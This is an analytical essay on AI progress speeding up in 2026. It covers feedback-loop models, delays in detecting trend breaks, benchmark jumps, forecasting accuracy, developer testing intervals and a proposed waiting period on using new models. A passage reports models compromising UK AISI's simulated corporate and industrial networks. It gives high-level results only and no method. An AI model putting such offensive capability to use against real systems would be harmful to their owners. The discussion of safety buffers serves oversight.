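Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. Informed people disagreed about whether the threshold had been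 met, even though it was set in advance and there was access to internal data.

### One speed-up per company?

The strongest objection to METR's reading relies only on public data. In a late 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist looks at each company's ECI record separately. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and was steady before and after. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025 and has looked steady since. The industry's record seemed continuous only because OpenAI led after the first speedup and Anthropic led after the second.

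nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's break, a year later than it did OpenAI's, because each company has sped up only once and by about the same factor. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the one from reinforcement learning, the leading company should now be progressing four times as fast as in 2023. Nobody credited the 2024 break to AI agents, which were too weak then to do much research.

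This explains the public scores more simply than METR's account does, though the two accounts are closer than they look. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and its 80 per cent figure refers to the acceleration a year later. Reinforcement learning could have started the faster trend, and AI assistance could since have taken over part of it. dprkay similarly guesses that progress was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently come close to twice the old pace.

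More data will help separate these possibilities. If reinforcement learning caused a one-time speedup, Anthropic's scores should continue along their new straight line, or flatten once the company can no longer increase that kind of training quickly. If AI assistance is the main cause and grows with each model, the line should steepen again.

### When the feedback runs away

AI that helps with AI research creates a loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson asks whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when compute is fixed.

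Whether software progress accelerates depends on how much each doubling increases research effort and how much more effort the next one needs. Software has doubled when a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. Each doubling improves the AI researchers, which multiplies research effort by m. The next doubling needs n times as much effort as the last because the easier ideas have gone, so it takes n/m times as long. If m is greater than n, each doubling is quicker than the one before and growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If m is smaller, the doublings get slower and the acceleration fades.

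Experiments need compute as well as researchers, which weakens the loop. A common model sets research effort equal to labour^w × compute^(1−w), where w is the weight of labour. Suppose that each doubling of software quadruples AI labour, compute is fixed, and n is 1.7.

| Weight of labour, w | Increase in effort, m | Next doubling takes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 12% longer | Fades |
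| 0.38 | 1.7 times | The same time | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 15% less time | Hyperbolic |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 36% less time | Hyperbolic |

If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would happen within 17 months at a weight of 0.7, and within 40 months at a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 0.3, doublings would slow down, and the sixth would take more than ten months. Nobody has measured the weight precisely enough to tell which of these cases applies.

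Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for acceleration but don't settle it. AI labour at Anthropic seems to have grown surprisingly fast for the gain in ability, which strengthens the first stage. Progress sped up even though training compute grew no faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. This is only weak evidence about the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up needs another explanation, such as hiring or research effort that produces more progress than people thought.

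A weak loop could also double the pace. Companies keep adding staff and compute, so even a loop too weak to accelerate progress indefinitely makes it permanently faster. If f is ln m/ln n, and f is below 1, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − f) times what it would have been without the loop. With f at one half, progress becomes twice as fast. METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values of f from 0.23 to 0.67, provided that the loop caused all of the speed-up and the pace has already settled. If the pace is still rising, f could be higher, and if f is above 1, the pace would never settle.

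Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. Davidson concludes that either outcome is still possible, and adds that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster even without a runaway feedback loop.

### How many models it takes to confirm a break

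Outsiders have been slow to learn of every recent change of pace.

| Measure | Date of the break | Good public evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | April 2024 | November 2025 or later | At least 19 months |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 months |
| Anthropic's AECI | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 months |

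Analysts estimated the dates in the second column afterwards. METR had suspected the change in time horizons by March 2025, but based this on only six models.

Some delay in detecting a change of pace is unavoidable because scores are noisy. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points (about right for the newest models on the ECI), and a new record-setting model arrives every two months. After the pace changes, scores move further from the old trend line with each new model. The table gives the number of models needed for a 90 per cent chance that the estimated change in slope exceeds twice its standard error.

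| Change of pace | Models after the break | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 8 | 16 months |
| 40% faster | 5 | 10 months |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 6 months |
| Three times as fast | 2 | 4 months |

These figures are minimums because they apply to an analyst who already knows the old trend exactly and when it might have changed. An analyst who has to search for the date needs stronger evidence. Large accelerations can be detected sooner, but they also leave less time to respond.

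If an AI system has an eight-hour time horizon when the doubling time drops from seven months to three and a half, it will reach month-long tasks in about 15 months instead of the 31 predicted by the old trend. If analysts need six months to confirm the change, nine months of warning remain. With a 13-month delay, as in the AECI's case, two months remain. With a 19-month delay, as with Epoch AI's finding, AI would have completed the month-long task before anyone had established that the trend had changed.

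Developers can find out earlier because they can test unreleased models. If a company scored a new internal version every month, it could confirm after four months, by the same calculation, that the pace had doubled. If it published those scores promptly, the public would have eleven months of warning in this example.

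## How much notice did recent capability jumps give?

Analysts need months to confirm a change in the pace of progress, but a test of a specific ability can also give notice if people see the score climb from the first successes and act before it nears the top. On the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, that climb took fourteen months. On the UK government's hardest simulated computer network, one OpenAI model never succeeded and a later one succeeded in every completed run, so there was no climb to observe. Most published forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were too slow, some by decades.

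### Fourteen months on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 and scored models on 48 private problems.

| Date | Model with the best score | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
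| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's September result also included a solution to the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI model had solved, according to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

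The halfway point is harder to date because the test changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7 others. If models could get no credit for those 19 problems, the highest possible score on the original test was 62 per cent, and GPT-5.2 Pro had reached half of that by January. If the faults rarely affected scores, the halfway point came after March. The time from halfway to near-complete success was therefore eight months at most and may have been much shorter.

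Few people expected this. In February 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* saw a 4 per cent chance of a score of 90 per cent or more by the end of the year. Their median forecast was about 64 per cent.

A simple extrapolation would have done better. If Tier 4 is a narrow test, steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each month. Going from 5 to 31 per cent in six months multiplies the odds by 8.5. At that rate the score would have reached 89 per cent in September and 96 per cent in December. The traders did have one good reason for caution, because the test had so many faulty problems that a score of 90 per cent might have been impossible. The forecast came true partly because Epoch AI repaired the test.

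Leaked answers probably do not explain the early part of the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. But Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50 per cent of the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen and 18 per cent of the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar gap for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 55 per cent of the unseen problems and 25 per cent of the others.

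Testers can get some extra notice by running a model many times, because the next model may reliably solve problems that the current one solves only occasionally. Epoch AI tried this on the easier Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of the problems in one run and 46 per cent at least once in 32 runs. Across all runs of all models, the total rose to 57 per cent, and Epoch AI guessed that it would stay below 70 per cent however many more runs were made.

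Five months later GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50 per cent in a single run, so the reruns had given five months' notice of that level. They gave no notice of the 94 per cent reached in September, although corrections to the test account for some of that rise. On Tier 4 the notice was shorter. By October 2025 models had together solved 19 per cent of the problems at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro solved the same share in a single run the next month.

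### From set problems to open ones

Progress on open problems came with less notice than progress on set problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists the main events of summer 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. On 19 July, a mathematician using Claude Fable 5 presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and on 1 August OpenAI published results on ten more problems. In September, only four months after the first of these results, OpenAI published what seems to be a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, though formal validation could take several years.

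Adamczewski and Bloom also built a successor to Tier 4 from 68 open problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300, a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, and four other models scored zero.

That low score is compatible with the famous results, because companies choose which problems to announce, can spend far more on each, and may use models that outsiders can't test. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that only successes are announced. A fixed set of problems avoids this selection. The score of 3 per cent is about where Tier 4 started in July 2025. That doesn't mean open problems will also take fourteen months, but the first sign of progress has now appeared.

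### The UK's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks without help. One of its smaller networks, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10.

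*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 6 successes for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show how much the model had improved. A model with a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt would succeed 3 times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt runs, and 6 times or more in about another quarter.

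AISI reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. But the developers' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show how either model would do against active defenders, or without the extra access.

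The first success on the small network came less than eight months before complete success on the hardest. Someone who watched only Zero Energy would have had no notice, because its score went from zero to the maximum between two tested models. Only the easier networks gave any warning, just as a written test gives earlier notice when its questions range widely in difficulty.

Even an accurate test can mislead if readers forget its conditions. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI reported that the same model succeeded against a hardened network. The two tests used different targets, and the setup error may explain part of the difference, but a reader of the September result could easily have concluded that this ability would not arrive before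 the next model.

### Two older forecasts

The best-known early forecasting miss concerns MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students. In August 2021, when the record score was 6.9 per cent, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of future records. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and about 52 per cent by 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent by June 2022. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8 per cent on a sample of the problems in September 2024, about three and a half years after the benchmark came out.

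Extrapolation did even worse than the forecasters on MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" extended the trend in model size and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40 per cent. Minerva passed that score with 540 billion, helped by training on technical text and writing out its reasoning. The extrapolation assumed that developers would keep using the same methods.

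In early 2022, Christiano gave an AI system about an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky gave it 16 per cent or more. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard in July 2024, one point short of gold. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that Gemini Deep Think reached gold standard a year later, with 35 points out of 42. This favours Yudkowsky, whose figure made the result twice as likely as Christiano's did, but one event is weak evidence about either forecaster. Even without either forecast, the silver-medal result gave a year's notice of the gold.

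### Who forecast the last eighteen months best?

The most useful recent comparison of AI forecasts with what happened is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which covers Todd's own forecasts and those of several groups.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
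| Todd, August 2025: FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: score on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
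| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. But forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

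*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a panel that Todd joined, uses "superforecaster" mainly for people who ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were about geopolitics, where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy.

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that closed in January 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast for the year was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. AI Forecast Ledger grades only the most prominent public predictions. It had settled five by August 2026, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four, such as AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, were too optimistic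 about the pace of progress. Todd's claim therefore fits surveys and panels better than it fits prominent public predictions.

Forecasts can also become outdated while a survey is still open. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours. All three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. That model already existed when the survey opened and, by Todd's dating, had already reached 3 hours.

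The same survey asked when the 80 per cent horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or about five months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and ten months at the older doubling time of seven months. Even at the slower pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

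Simple extrapolation beat most expert judgement over these eighteen months if the forecaster used the recent trend. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By early March that seemed clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours with METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 would have given about 40 hours. Todd similarly placed early forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one.

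It is easier to pick the right trend in hindsight. In early 2025 it was reasonable to guess that progress would return to the slower pace, and the MATH forecast shows that a trend line can greatly underestimate progress. Extrapolation also requires past results. Before May 2026 there was no series of scores on famous open problems, and Todd gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving one like the Millennium problems by the end of 2027.

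### What uses up the notice

Developers see and use new abilities first. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in its forthcoming Astra model. That level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world systems without human help. OpenAI released the model in September, giving the public about a month's notice, more than it usually gets. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released a large set of new results from an internal model, so mathematicians learned what the model could do from work it had already finished.

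Testing also uses up some of the notice. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra came more than two months after the model's release. Correcting faults in a test can take even longer. Epoch AI made its major correction to Tier 4 eleven months after the test's launch, when the best models were already much of the way to the top of the scale.

A model can also become more capable after it is tested, without further training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from a test that puts models in unfamiliar environments whose rules they must work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9 per cent and cost less to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the higher figure. A tester who had only the standard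 software would have reported that the model had plenty of room to improve.

GPT-5's score on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath similarly rose from 25 to 29 per cent when Epoch AI let it use ten times as many tokens. The larger allowance became standard in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Google's "AI co-mathematician", a system of cooperating agents, scored 48 per cent on Tier 4, compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, according to AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*. Records for single models took more than four months to rise that far.

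In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared the gains from better prompting, tools, fine-tuning and similar techniques with the gains from more training compute. They estimated that most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Adding a few of them to a model can therefore give it abilities that people would have expected only from its successor, based on the model's original test.

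### How often should developers test?

A developer that tests at intervals needs a safety buffer, which is the gap between the capability level that sets off an alarm and the level that is dangerous. If the buffer is too small, a model can score below the alarm level on one test and exceed the dangerous level before the next.

The first safety policies set the interval between tests in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's framework from the same year used a factor of two, and Google DeepMind's used a factor of six a year later. Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger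 level, which covered the fourfold interval and left a margin of 1.5 times for surprises. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a single good technique could use up that whole margin.

If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make it three times as effective each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and quadruples in about six months. In those six months, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months, and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. To keep growth between tests at 1.8-fold, a developer on the faster trend would have to test about every three months.

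Unlike a fixed calendar date, a rule based on effective compute would make that adjustment automatically if faster growth in effective compute caused the faster trend. But effective compute is hard to measure when much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning and tools, and a developer that underestimates it will test too late.

The buffer must also cover the time it takes to run the test and act on the result. If the horizon doubles every d months, the buffer, as a multiple of the horizon, should be at least

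2^((interval + testing time + response time)/d) × gain from better tools.

The table gives the measured horizon at which the alarm should go off. The calculation assumes that the danger level is a horizon of one month (167 hours), that testing takes one month and responding takes two, and that better tools could make the horizon 1.5 times as long.

| Time between tests | Alarm level at a 7-month doubling | Alarm level at a 3.6-month doubling |
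|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 46 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 months | 61 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 month | 75 hours | 52 hours |

The best models can already do tasks that take professionals about 40 hours. At the older pace, a developer that tests every six months would not need to raise an alarm yet. At the recent pace, it should have raised one when models reached about 20 hours, and only monthly tests would leave any margin. Few developers could time professionals on enough long tasks to measure these levels well, so in practice the buffers should be larger.

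Newer rules tie tests to events such as internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally. This checks a new model earlier than a test before public release would. Such a rule can still miss an old model that has gained abilities from new tools, which Anthropic's three-month check was meant to catch.

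### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed guaranteeing some of this time by law. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November, he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

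At a 3.6-month doubling time, horizons grow about 1.5-fold in 60 days and 1.8-fold in 90. A 90-day wait at this pace spans as much progress as six months did at the old one. The 14-day version would barely cover METR's testing, which usually takes one to two weeks. The 90-day version would leave room for that testing and perhaps for a study as long as AISI's, but little time to act on late results unless the agency extended the wait.

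Making researchers wait before using each new model slows progress by less than people might expect, because they carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses only weakly support each other because both rely on the same group's modelling, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures are.

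These delays are all shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his September essay, hoped pacing might provide. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, along with a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

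The wait also applies only to using a new model to help build the next one. A company could still sell the model or use it for other work on the first day, subject to any other rules, so the proposal does little to lengthen the notice of a new cyber capability. Its main benefit is that outsiders could test the model before it helps build its successor. Even this first voluntary step came several months after the acceleration that prompted it, and at the recent pace the time horizon more than doubles in that time.
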